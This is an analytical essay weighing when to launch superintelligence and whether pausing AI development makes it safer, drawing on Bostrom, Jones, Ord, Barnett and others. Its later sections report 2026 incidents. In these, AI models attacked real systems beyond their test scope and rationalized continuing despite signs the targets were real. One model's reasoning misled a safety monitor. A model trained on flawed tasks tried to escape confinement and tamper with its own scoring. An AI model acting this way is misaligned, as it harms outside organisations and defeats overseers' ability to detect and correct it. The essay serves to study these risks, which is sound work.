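In these models, longer lives justify much more risk than greater wealth does. An earlier model, from the economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), helps explain why. Jones considered how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

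A simple calculation along these lines shows how sensitive it can be. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that growth stops when people switch the AI off. If c is consumption, u(c) is the well-being it provides in a year and u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more unit, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is:

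v = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Running the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption from then on but risks losing 1% of all future life. The risk is worth taking until v reaches 10, the ratio of the two percentages. v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for additional goods.

If v is 6 today and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, v reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer and have accepted a 33% total risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of 4.4%. The acceptable risk can therefore differ more than sevenfold depending on how much rich people gain from more money.

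Jones also found that people should accept much more total risk if AI reduces mortality. A person who already owns everything she wants gains little from a higher income, but she may still want another 50 healthy years. Economic growth alone is therefore a much weaker reason to risk extinction than a cure for ageing.

Jones assumes a constant yearly risk, so in his model using AI for longer is always more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress can reduce the total risk, because a society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to pay for safety.

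### How much depends on curing ageing

The assumption of a 1,400-year life also strongly affects the timing. Suppose a successful launch gave people 60 years instead, and the risk started at 50%. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the best wait would grow from 9.4 to 19.5 years. If it fell by only 1% a year, the best choice would change from launching at once to waiting 74 years, by which time most people now alive would be dead.

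Bostrom told a commenter that he had chosen 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that his later models, which include discounting and risk aversion, would not always favour an immediate launch even if people could live for a billion years.

He also has a good reply to anyone who merely doubts that superintelligence would cure ageing. Even with only a one in ten chance of a cure, and no gain otherwise, a successful launch gives people 176 years on average, and the now-or-never limit is 77%. A small chance of an enormous gain can dominate an average, so the result depends on a possibility with very little evidence behind it. Anyone wary of staking everything on a small chance has reason to reject the average as a guide.

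People might also live much longer without superintelligence. Several commenters proposed more research on ageing, or on cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures so that later medicine might revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a slower approach to AI, but said that progress against ageing has been slow so far and that hardly anyone has signed up for cryonics. A critic answered that the paper covers what would happen if mortality fell but doesn't estimate how likely that is. This is a serious gap, because if there is a good chance of major medical progress in the next 30 years, the young would lose much less by waiting.

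### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit objected, in a comment on the forum version, that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the paper's moral view as correct. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics that is worth examining separately. He also argues that the effects of caring about family may roughly cancel out, since grandparents might want to delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people might want to hurry it for their parents' sake.

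That reply covers affection for living relatives but not the hope that humanity will continue. One commenter reran the basic model and found that even modest concern for later generations changes the best launch date considerably. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people alive today is eight months, which gives them an expected 1,120 more years of life. If they waited 11 years, they could still expect 1,008 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. Anyone willing to give up a tenth of their expected life to make extinction two-thirds less likely should prefer the longer wait.

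Another commenter defended the paper by pointing out that birth rates are falling and that people spend their money mainly on themselves and their living families. This suggests that most people care more about the living than about distant descendants. But they could care far more about the living and still be willing to give up that tenth.

Haggstrom doubts that people would take these gambles even for their own benefit. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, and people who have never had the prospect of centuries in good health may not know what they would choose. But if he is right, the paper assumes far too little risk aversion. With its exponent of 0.74, the highest acceptable risk in a now-or-never choice is still 93%. A person who refused a 1% risk would have to regard 1,400 years of life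 as hardly better than 40.

### Who gains and who takes the risk

Average remaining life can rise even when most people gain nothing. Suppose that 1% of the world's population gets the 1,400 years and everyone else keeps their 40. If the launch succeeds, the average rises to 53.6 years, so launching increases the expected average as long as the risk of extinction is below 25%. But 99% of people would face that risk for no benefit. Bostrom discusses how the best date differs between old and young or rich and poor, but his models give everyone the same longer life if the launch succeeds.

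Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A commenter inferred that the now-or-never model treats a 97% risk of extinction as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but the commenter considered the extinction risk even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

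Bostrom replied that killing randomly chosen people may be morally different from letting technology progress, even when the numbers match. He added that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which also matters to many people. Both points are reasonable, but they imply that life expectancy alone cannot determine which risks are acceptable.

### Consent and the use of the paper

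A surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he criticises the paper for never discussing consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the options can help no matter who decides. He is right that analysing the risks does not settle who should choose. But a patient who accepts surgery risks mainly her own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Surgeons can also tell a patient how many earlier patients survived, and no such record exists for superintelligence.

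A ban also raises a problem of consent, because it would stop a dying person from taking a risk they wanted to take. A majority vote would leave some people with a decision they opposed, whether it favored a launch or a ban. It would still be better than letting a few executives decide.

Haggstrom also objects to how people will use the paper. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which would let its author disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations while others treated them as advice. He is especially worried that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, might read the paper as encouragement to go faster. Kulveit also predicted that people would quote it to support a vague sense that acceleration is desirable.

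Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. The paper does say that it supports no particular policy by itself. But its opening sentence presents the surgery comparison without conditions, and readers learn only in the next sentence that the analysis takes a person-affecting view. The comparison and the harbour slogan are much easier to remember than the assumptions behind them.

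## What changes when future generations count

Bostrom's models of launch timing count only people who are already alive. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what people do now. At first, this seems to make the case for speed much stronger, because a civilisation that spread among the stars could support far more people than Earth can, and each year of delay is a year in which none of them live.

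### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss in *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. If each person lived about a century, every second of delay in settling it would forgo more than 10^13 (ten trillion) lives. A more speculative estimate, which assumes that computers powered by the stars run simulated minds, is about 10^29 lives a second.

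A utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of well-being, would then consider speeding up technology better than almost any other way of doing good. Someone who cares about friendship or noble character reaches the same conclusion, as long as they don't think a good life counts for less because many other people have one or because it comes later.

Bostrom then shows that the same reasoning puts safety first. Let T be the number of years that the good future would last, D the length of a delay, p the risk of an existential catastrophe without the delay, and Δp the amount by which the delay cuts that risk. Without the delay, humanity can expect (1 − p) × T good years. With it, humanity can expect (1 − p + Δp) × (T − D). The delay is worthwhile when:

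Δp > (1 − p) × D / (T − D)

Since T is so large, the right-hand side is never much more than D / T. If the good future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, so cutting the risk by one percentage point makes up for the delay. Even if the future is much shorter, a small cut in risk still makes up for a long delay.

| Length of the good future | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay | Delay worth accepting for a one-point cut |
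|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.01 points | 100 years |
| 1 million years | 0.0001 points | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 0.0000001 points | 10 million years |

The number of lives per second cancels out of the formula because it multiplies the losses from delay and extinction equally. The argument therefore works on the accelerationist's own terms, without requiring a dislike of technology or a preference for a small or quiet civilisation. Anyone who thinks one lost second is a tragedy because of the lives it could have held has to count extinction in the same way, as a loss of about 30 million billion seconds.

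The argument favours whichever pace makes a catastrophe less likely, so it supports a delay only if the delay reduces that risk. The argument also depends on who counts. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone concerned with existing people has to balance those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe, and should therefore give more weight to speed. His 2026 paper works out that balance, so the two papers are consistent.

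According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss from settling space late, but writers who cite it usually mean the loss from never settling space.

### When faster progress also brings the end closer

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that plots how well humanity is doing at each moment. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he uses this curve to ask how valuable it would be for all progress, including in science, the economy, laws and morals, to happen one year earlier. The curve mostly rises, so shifting it a year earlier seems to make nearly every later year better.

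Ord objects that the curve has to end, and that the value of the shift depends on what ends it. Suppose humanity has five years left, with a quality of life of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. If an asteroid will strike at the end of the fifth year whatever people do, advancing progress by a year gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. But if a dangerous invention will end humanity once people reach the stage after 5, advancing progress also brings the end a year closer, and humanity gets only 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

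The death of the Sun and supervolcanoes are the same kind of ending as the asteroid, while nuclear war, exhausted resources, a slow decline into bureaucracy and destruction by a misaligned AI are the same kind as the invention. The historical evidence that progress has made people healthier and richer would be the same whichever kind of ending lies ahead, so we can't use it to tell which to expect.

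Ord does not conclude that advancing progress is bad, and a simple extension of his model gives accelerationists some comfort. Let A be the quality of life now, B the quality in the extra year gained if the end date is fixed, and q the probability that the end moves forward with progress. Moving everything forward by a year is good on average when:

(1 − q) × B > A

If life at the end will be ten times as good as it is now, this holds for any q below 90%. However, the calculation assumes that all progress is brought forward equally. Faster AI would push technology ahead of laws and moral norms, which might change the chance of a catastrophe as well as its date, and by Bostrom's arithmetic even a tiny change in that chance matters more than a year's difference in timing. Ord is open to "differential progress", which means advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. Buterin's defensive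 accelerationism is one such proposal. But as Ord points out, if advancing everything is harmful and advancing some parts is good, advancing only the remaining parts is probably even worse than advancing everything.

One reader's first reaction, in *Responses to Toby Ord’s critique of progress studies*, was that he assumes a zero discount rate. A positive rate does change the result. If people value everything 3% less for each year they have to wait, a one-year delay makes the whole future worth about 3% less, however long it lasts. To make up for this, the delay would have to cut the risk by up to three points, about four times the break-even figure for people alive today. (This counts the years before the good future as worth nothing, so it somewhat overstates the cost of waiting.)

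A small discount on future benefits is reasonable because humanity might not survive to enjoy them. Discounting lives merely because they come later is much harder to defend. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one person today counts for as much as 2.6 million people five centuries from now. Ord describes a case for progress that relies on this second kind of discounting as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today", and doubts that advocates of progress want it endorsed on those grounds.

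### An AI civilisation in place of a human one

Barnett accepts Bostrom's reasoning about an asteroid, because an asteroid could leave nothing behind that was capable of settling the stars. In his 2026 essay on the trade-offs between delay and risk, he argues that AI is different. Machines able to destroy humanity would presumably keep running, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space. The deaths of eight billion people would be an absolute disaster, but he calls it a "catastrophe of replacement" rather than an astronomical loss. If he is right, people should weigh those deaths against the lives that AI could save, without counting the vast number of possible future lives.

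In 2025 he had also argued that someone who says an AI takeover would destroy the value of the future, but gives no reason to think the AIs' lives would be worth less than human ones, seems to be biased in favour of the human species for its own sake. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, made this charge more bluntly when he called Elon Musk a "specieist", in an exchange quoted in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

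The philosopher William MacAskill largely accepts the point about replacement. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he writes that AI would probably go on building a civilisation after a takeover, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long term has to argue that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He thinks even the asteroid case partly involves replacement. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation, and if none did, there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our region. Together, these estimates imply about a three-in-four chance that another civilisation would replace ours. If its members' lives were as good as ours, preventing extinction would be worth a quarter of what Bostrom's arithmetic implies, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk would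 justify a delay of 2.5 million years instead of ten million.

David Denkenberger replied to Barnett that the stakes are still astronomical unless an AI civilisation would be worth almost exactly as much as a human one. If it were worth 90% as much, an AI takeover would reduce the future's value by a tenth, and cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point would justify a delay of a million years.

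Denkenberger's point shows how large the stakes are but not which civilisation is better. If AI successors would create more value than humans, preventing a takeover would be a mistake, so the point supports caution only if there is some reason to expect them to be worse. Barnett argued in 2025 that the evidence is too thin to favour either side, so people should withhold judgement.

Replacement also requires machines that can survive without people. Toby Tremlett, another commenter, noted that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before machines could run power stations by themselves. Tremlett considers this unlikely, but if it happened, no AI civilisation would replace humanity, and Bostrom's original argument would apply in full.

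### Whether the successors would feel anything

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the dispute over successors as a number, λ. When λ is 0, AI is only a tool, and whatever it consumes for itself is waste. When λ is 1, AI systems are humanity's descendants, and a collapse in human consumption is acceptable if they benefit enough. Someone who sets λ at 1 still has to find out whether the machines have any welfare to count, and many people would say they have none if they feel nothing.

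Barnett thinks this worry comes from a deep confusion about consciousness, because it assumes that biological matter has a special quality that computers lack. That is too dismissive, since researchers disagree about this assumption. Computational functionalism is the theory that the right kind of computation gives rise to consciousness wherever it occurs. Biological naturalism ties consciousness to living systems, which would mean that AI on computer chips will never be conscious. According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), functionalism has been dominant for decades, but biological naturalism has recently gained support. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that the failure of functionalism would very probably be enough to rule out conscious digital AI, even if biological naturalism is also false.

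Surveys also find plenty of support for Barnett's side. In a poll of philosophers cited by *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI could be conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts' median estimate was a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, and they gave a 65% chance that someone will create one by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important may be overrepresented in the sample. The experts disagreed about whether these minds would have good lives.

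A stronger objection does not depend on biology. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that machines could be conscious but doubt that a superintelligence would have much use for consciousness. The computer Deep Blue played excellent chess without feeling pleasure or pain. They argue that a feature of minds will survive into the distant future mainly if some powerful agent wants it to. Humans would presumably want happy, conscious beings around, whereas an AI with other goals might build unconscious machines because they do the same work with fewer resources.

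Yudkowsky and Soares guess that there is "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and a lower chance that it would care about happy experiences. Even if Barnett is right that silicon can do whatever neurons can, a superintelligence capable of joy could still fill a galaxy with machines that feel none.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an earlier essay by Barnett, suggests that many people think poorly of AI successors because they picture a machine that turns everything into paperclips. He bases this partly on a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence of their reasons. But he is right that an AI trained on human writing need not have random goals.

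How an AI takes over is also evidence about its values. An AI that killed eight billion people to get its way would have shown little concern for other minds, and it would be surprising if it then cared much about the welfare of new ones. A defender of AI successors could reply that factory farms show humans don't reliably care about other minds either. That is a good reason to want human values to improve before anyone makes them permanent, but it is hardly a reason to hand the future to whichever AI seizes it.

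Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar argument to answer the charge of bias. They say they care about minds of every kind and hope humanity will one day build minds that surpass it. They oppose giving the first superintelligence absolute power because most possible minds would not value variety or other people's happiness, and such a mind could prevent every other kind of civilisation from arising. Someone can therefore oppose an AI takeover out of concern for future AIs as well as for humans.

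### Predicting the next billion years

Barnett's second argument is that nobody can predict effects over such long periods. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, even with a great deal of data. Almost nobody would accept a catastrophic war today just because someone had calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. He thinks people should be just as reluctant to let living patients die for the sake of distant generations.

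Some distant effects are easier to predict than others. Charlie Guthmann imagines someone five million years ago learning that humans would one day exist. That person could not have foreseen much detail, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and that there would be fewer chimpanzees. The effect of total extinction is even easier to predict, because if no intelligent life ever returned, nobody would have a good life. It is much harder to predict what an AI civilisation would be like, so this part of Barnett's argument is strongest when he combines it with the idea that AI would replace humans.

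MacAskill argues that the future may soon become more predictable, because advanced technology could stop values from changing. The future would then be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. He describes how a dominant government could make a constitution permanent by training an AGI to enforce it and giving the AGI control of the police and army. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design citizens who approved of them. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them.

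None of this would have to work perfectly from the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for forty.

Critics dispute both halves of this reply. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that one power could impose its values everywhere forever, and adds that it would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. The first objection matters more, because a billion years of influence would still be enough for Bostrom's arithmetic. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that some effects could last but objects that MacAskill has not shown whether they would be good. Immortal rulers, for example, might entrench their mistakes or might have time to learn from them. An authority that governments set up to enforce a pause could also entrench itself, which is close to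 the future Verdon fears most.

Unpredictability weakens cosmic arguments for speed at least as much. If nobody can foresee how present choices will affect distant galaxies, accelerationists cannot claim that each second gained saves ten trillion lives, or that speed helps intelligence spread to the stars. Barnett avoids this inconsistency by basing his case on people alive today.

But Barnett's own forecasts may not be reliable either. Vasco Grilo, a commenter who broadly agrees with him, suggests that prediction is hard because of how much the world changes, however many years that takes. If the world economy started growing ten times as fast, people might be able to foresee only a few years ahead instead of decades. Barnett expects AI to cause very rapid growth, and the medical benefits he promises would arrive well after that growth began. Guthmann makes the same complaint more simply,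 saying that Barnett can't claim ignorance about the harms and then treat the benefits as guaranteed.

### Whether delay only postpones the same outcome

Barnett's third argument is that the effects of a delay would fade over the long run. Preventing an AI takeover now does not ensure that humans stay in control for a billion years. If they eventually lose control anyway, preventing a takeover now gains them a few more decades or centuries, which is almost nothing on an astronomical scale.

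Denkenberger, who thinks humanity probably will lose control one day, answers that this makes the gain negligible only if the loss is certain. His objection and the earlier ones fit into one formula. Let v be the value of an AI civilisation as a share of the value of a human one, and s the chance that preventing a takeover now has a lasting effect. In years of delay, a one-point cut in the risk of takeover is worth:

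0.01 × T × (1 − v) × s

If T is a billion years, v is 90% and s is 1%, the result is 10,000 years. Barnett refuses to accept a ten-year delay in exchange for a one-point cut. For the result to fall below ten years, (1 − v) × s would have to be less than one in a million. That could be true if AI successors are expected to be just as good as humans, because 1 − v would then be zero. It is much harder to justify such a small value by arguing that humans will probably lose control anyway.

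Barnett could fairly object that nobody has measured v or s, and that multiplying an enormous T by two guesses can justify almost any sacrifice. Anyone who distrusts Bostrom's recent models because they justify risking so much for a small chance of curing ageing should be wary of this formula too.

Another reply to Barnett is that even if AIs will one day run the world, a delay could affect which AIs do. If developers used the time to learn how to build systems that care about other minds, the transition would lead to a better civilisation, and MacAskill's mechanisms might then preserve the difference. Barnett is right that a pause must bring about some lasting improvement of this sort to have astronomical benefits, so merely keeping humans in charge for another ten years would not be enough.

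### Which moral assumptions favour haste

The table compares the positions. It assumes, where it matters, that a delay would make AI somewhat safer.

| Moral or factual assumption | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Future lives count fully, and AI successors would probably create less of value | Caution | A lasting loss outweighs any realistic delay |
| Intelligence counts in any form, whatever it feels or wants | Haste | Little is lost if machines replace people |
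| Benefits count for several per cent less with each year of waiting | Usually haste | The far future counts for almost nothing |
| Future lives count fully, but AI successors' lives would be just as good | Depends on estimates | The main loss from a takeover is the deaths of people then alive |
| Only people alive today count | Depends on estimates | The answer turns on the risk, how fast it falls and whether AI can cure ageing |
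| Nobody can predict the far future | Depends on estimates | The cosmic arguments for haste and for caution both fail |

Few people hold any of these views in pure form, and someone can care about future generations without multiplying by the number of stars. If only people alive today count, a one-year delay breaks even when it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points. If someone thinks losing all future generations would be as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, extinction becomes twice as bad and the break-even reduction falls to 0.38 points. If they think it would be nine times as bad, the reduction needed falls to 0.076 points. A pause that cut the risk by half a point a year would therefore be worthwhile to someone who values all later generations together as highly as the present one, but not to someone who gives them no weight.

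## Whether going slower makes AI safer

Every calculation of how long to wait assumes that developers can use the time to make AI safer. Barnett doubts that they would achieve much. In his view, aircraft, cars, electrical systems, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because society gained experience using them on a large scale. Ordinary use exposed problems, and engineers fixed them in the next version. Halting development would mostly interrupt this process. He thinks language models fit the pattern, since they have become better at doing what users want and at following their safety rules.

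### Learning from use

Using a technology does expose faults that its designers missed, but sometimes engineers can fix them only after halting its use and running tests to find the cause. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, changed the parts that engineers suspected, and resumed flights in March without knowing the cause. A second Comet broke up in April. This time the aircraft stayed grounded while engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure to simulate repeated flights. They found the cause when the metal cracked from fatigue, and a redesigned Comet entered service in 1958.

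Lifts are a worse example for Barnett. In 1854, Elisha Otis demonstrated the brake that stops a lift when its rope breaks. A New York shop installed his first passenger lift three years later.

Learning from use works best when failures are visible, limited and recoverable. A plane crash is hard to miss, it kills a small fraction of the people who fly, and airlines can ground similar aircraft until engineers have repaired them. Leaded petrol was much harder to learn from because it damaged children's brains gradually, in ways doctors could not easily trace to exhaust fumes. Drivers used it for about half a century before most rich countries began to phase it out. A misaligned superintelligence could fail all three conditions if it hid its aims, acted in many places at once and stopped people from correcting it.

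In January 2026, Barnett replied that nobody had found evidence of such hidden aims in existing models, and that a bare logical possibility is a poor basis for policy. Later that year, several AI companies reported serious failures, which allow a better test of his argument.

### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' real computer systems without permission. The models were taking cybersecurity tests. They had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

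These failures were not very visible. Anthropic began looking for them in July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A search of about 141,000 test records found three incidents but missed one from January, which was found only in August, when staff were collecting records for an outside review. By then three more models had done something similar. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

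Understanding the incidents took even longer. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Researchers then reran the models from points partway through the records and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried them most, was more likely to mention possible harm when there were stronger signs that its surroundings were real, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

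The incidents were limited in scope. Each involved a single copy of a model that kept trying to complete its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what happened. Luck played a part, since one model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real but carried on in most reruns. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

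The failures were also recoverable. Anthropic notified the organisations affected and changed its tests. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This supports Barnett's claim that later versions improve. But 30% is a high rate for severe harm, and Anthropic is unsure how well its simulations predict real-world behaviour.

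The evidence on hidden aims is mixed. The lack of concealment supports Barnett's view. But Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, and measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less confident than it claimed. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which accepted that the surroundings were simulated and so would have raised no alarm. These findings are far from proof of a secret plan, but they make one more than just a logical possibility.

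The biggest difficulty for Barnett is that the damage may have been limited only because the models' capabilities were limited. In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

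In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses the OpenAI incident, in which a large group of AI agents attacked systems that had nothing to do with their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks an equally misaligned group with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. By this reasoning, if AI systems do little harm only because their abilities are limited, their safety record is poor evidence about more capable systems.

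### What companies did with their pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule under which automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test immediately.

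In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the resulting changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. A model must now go through one review before staff can use it and another before release.

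Most of these changes concern containment and oversight, so they do little to change a model's goals. But they make its failures easier to notice and stop, which is necessary for learning from its use.

Anthropic used its own pauses partly to work on its models' behaviour. AI models learn partly by practising tasks that earn a reward, and a badly designed task lets a model earn the reward by cheating. In April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month. It found faults in more than a tenth of the tasks it was using, and removed the faulty ones until their designers had fixed them. Researchers later deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its confinement and tamper with its own scoring. None of the released models they tested behaved as badly. The experiment identified a likely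 cause of dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk, although it was the kind of laboratory work that Barnett thinks rarely makes a technology much safer.

This doesn't prove that the companies had to stop to make the repairs. They are reporting on themselves, and no similar company made the same changes while training continued. OpenAI's August pause did not prevent the problem in September. Anthropic admits that its spring work overlooked tests run by outside partners, where its incidents happened. The pauses do show that developers had useful work to do with a few extra weeks.

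Barnett's argument is also stronger against withdrawing existing models than against slowing the release of new ones. A rule that holds back only the next model leaves people free to use the current one and gives them longer to learn from it. Suppose a fault takes seven months to find, as the January incident did. A company that releases a model every three months will have released two more by then, perhaps with the same fault, while a company that releases one a year will find the fault before its next release. One commenter on Barnett's essay, titotal, agreed that people learn to adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that this is harder when change is very fast.

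### How a pause can fail

Even if developers can use extra time well, a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In most of them, the pause comes at a bad time, shifts AI work to other developers, lets hardware and algorithms accumulate, is enforced by coercion or becomes permanent.

If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Ignored warnings could also discredit the people who gave them if no catastrophe follows. The 2023 open letter is a partial test. Developers ignored its call for a six-month pause and no catastrophe followed, yet by September 2026 the heads of leading laboratories were calling for a slowdown themselves. Amodei still thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently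 as agents. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Grace's list of common arguments against slowing down includes a similar one, that safety work may be most productive just before someone builds the dangerous system. The 2026 incidents support this, because researchers could hardly have studied how a model rationalizes continuing an attack before models could carry one out.

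Displacement means the work continues somewhere else, such as in a less careful company, a secret programme or a military project exempt from the rules. Countries that sign an agreement may also cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. A mild form of displacement occurred in August 2026, when one company paused and its closest rival did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. How much displacement matters depends on the length of the pause. A leader that is three months ahead can stop for eleven days and keep most of its lead, but would lose all of it by stopping for a year.

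The third danger is an overhang, a stock of better chips and algorithms that builds up while AI development is paused. When the pause ends, developers could use all of it at once, and AI might advance more suddenly and dangerously than if progress had been steady. The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. If better chips and algorithms tripled the effective computing power available each year, a 60-day pause would add about 20%, whereas a five-year pause would multiply it by 243. The second figure is probably too high, because much of the demand for new chips comes from AI companies, and investors would build fewer factories if those companies had to stop. No AI pause has lasted long enough to test any of this. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, uses "overhang" for something that fast progress in models creates, and argues that pacing would suit the leading laboratories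 because it would give them time to reduce it.

Enforcing a pause might require powers that a government could later abuse, and Bostrom fears that they could push the world towards totalitarianism. Barnett similarly argues that society-wide caution usually means coercion and less freedom to experiment. The danger depends on what officials have to inspect. Auditors can inspect a few companies with enormous data centres without anyone watching the public, but if dangerous models could run on ordinary computers, a ban would need far more intrusive surveillance. Bostrom notes that a long pause could lead to that situation if hardware kept improving. He also warns of rules that create paperwork without reducing the risk, and there is better evidence for this in other fields, such as medicine, where ethics boards held up trials.

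A temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who always intends to jump in a minute later. It could happen even if nobody procrastinates, because the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting another few decades may suit them. By the time it no longer does, younger people with the same reasons to wait may have replaced them. Among past pauses, the recombinant DNA moratorium gave way to guidelines and OpenAI resumed training after eleven days, but the American ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted about thirty years. A pause with an expiry date is less likely to become permanent, because its supporters have to win the argument again to extend it.

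Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, which carry these dangers to different degrees.

| | Leading company uses up its lead | One government imposes a moratorium | Countries agree on a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it can last | Until a rival catches up, probably months | Longer, if the public supports it | Potentially for ever |
| Where the work could go | To rivals, which ends the pause | Abroad, or to an exempt military | To countries that refuse to sign, or secret programmes |
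| Enforcement needed | None | National regulators | International inspection |
| Risk of permanence | Low | Moderate, and higher if hostility to AI brought it about | Highest |

He also worries about a recession and political violence. There is little evidence about either, because pauses so far have been too short and narrow to affect a whole economy.

### Slowing down to get the benefits

Some people who share accelerationists' goals still support steering or delay. Buterin is the clearest example. He introduced defensive accelerationism in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), where he agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good. He wants to speed up protective technologies, including vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and resilient supplies of food and energy.

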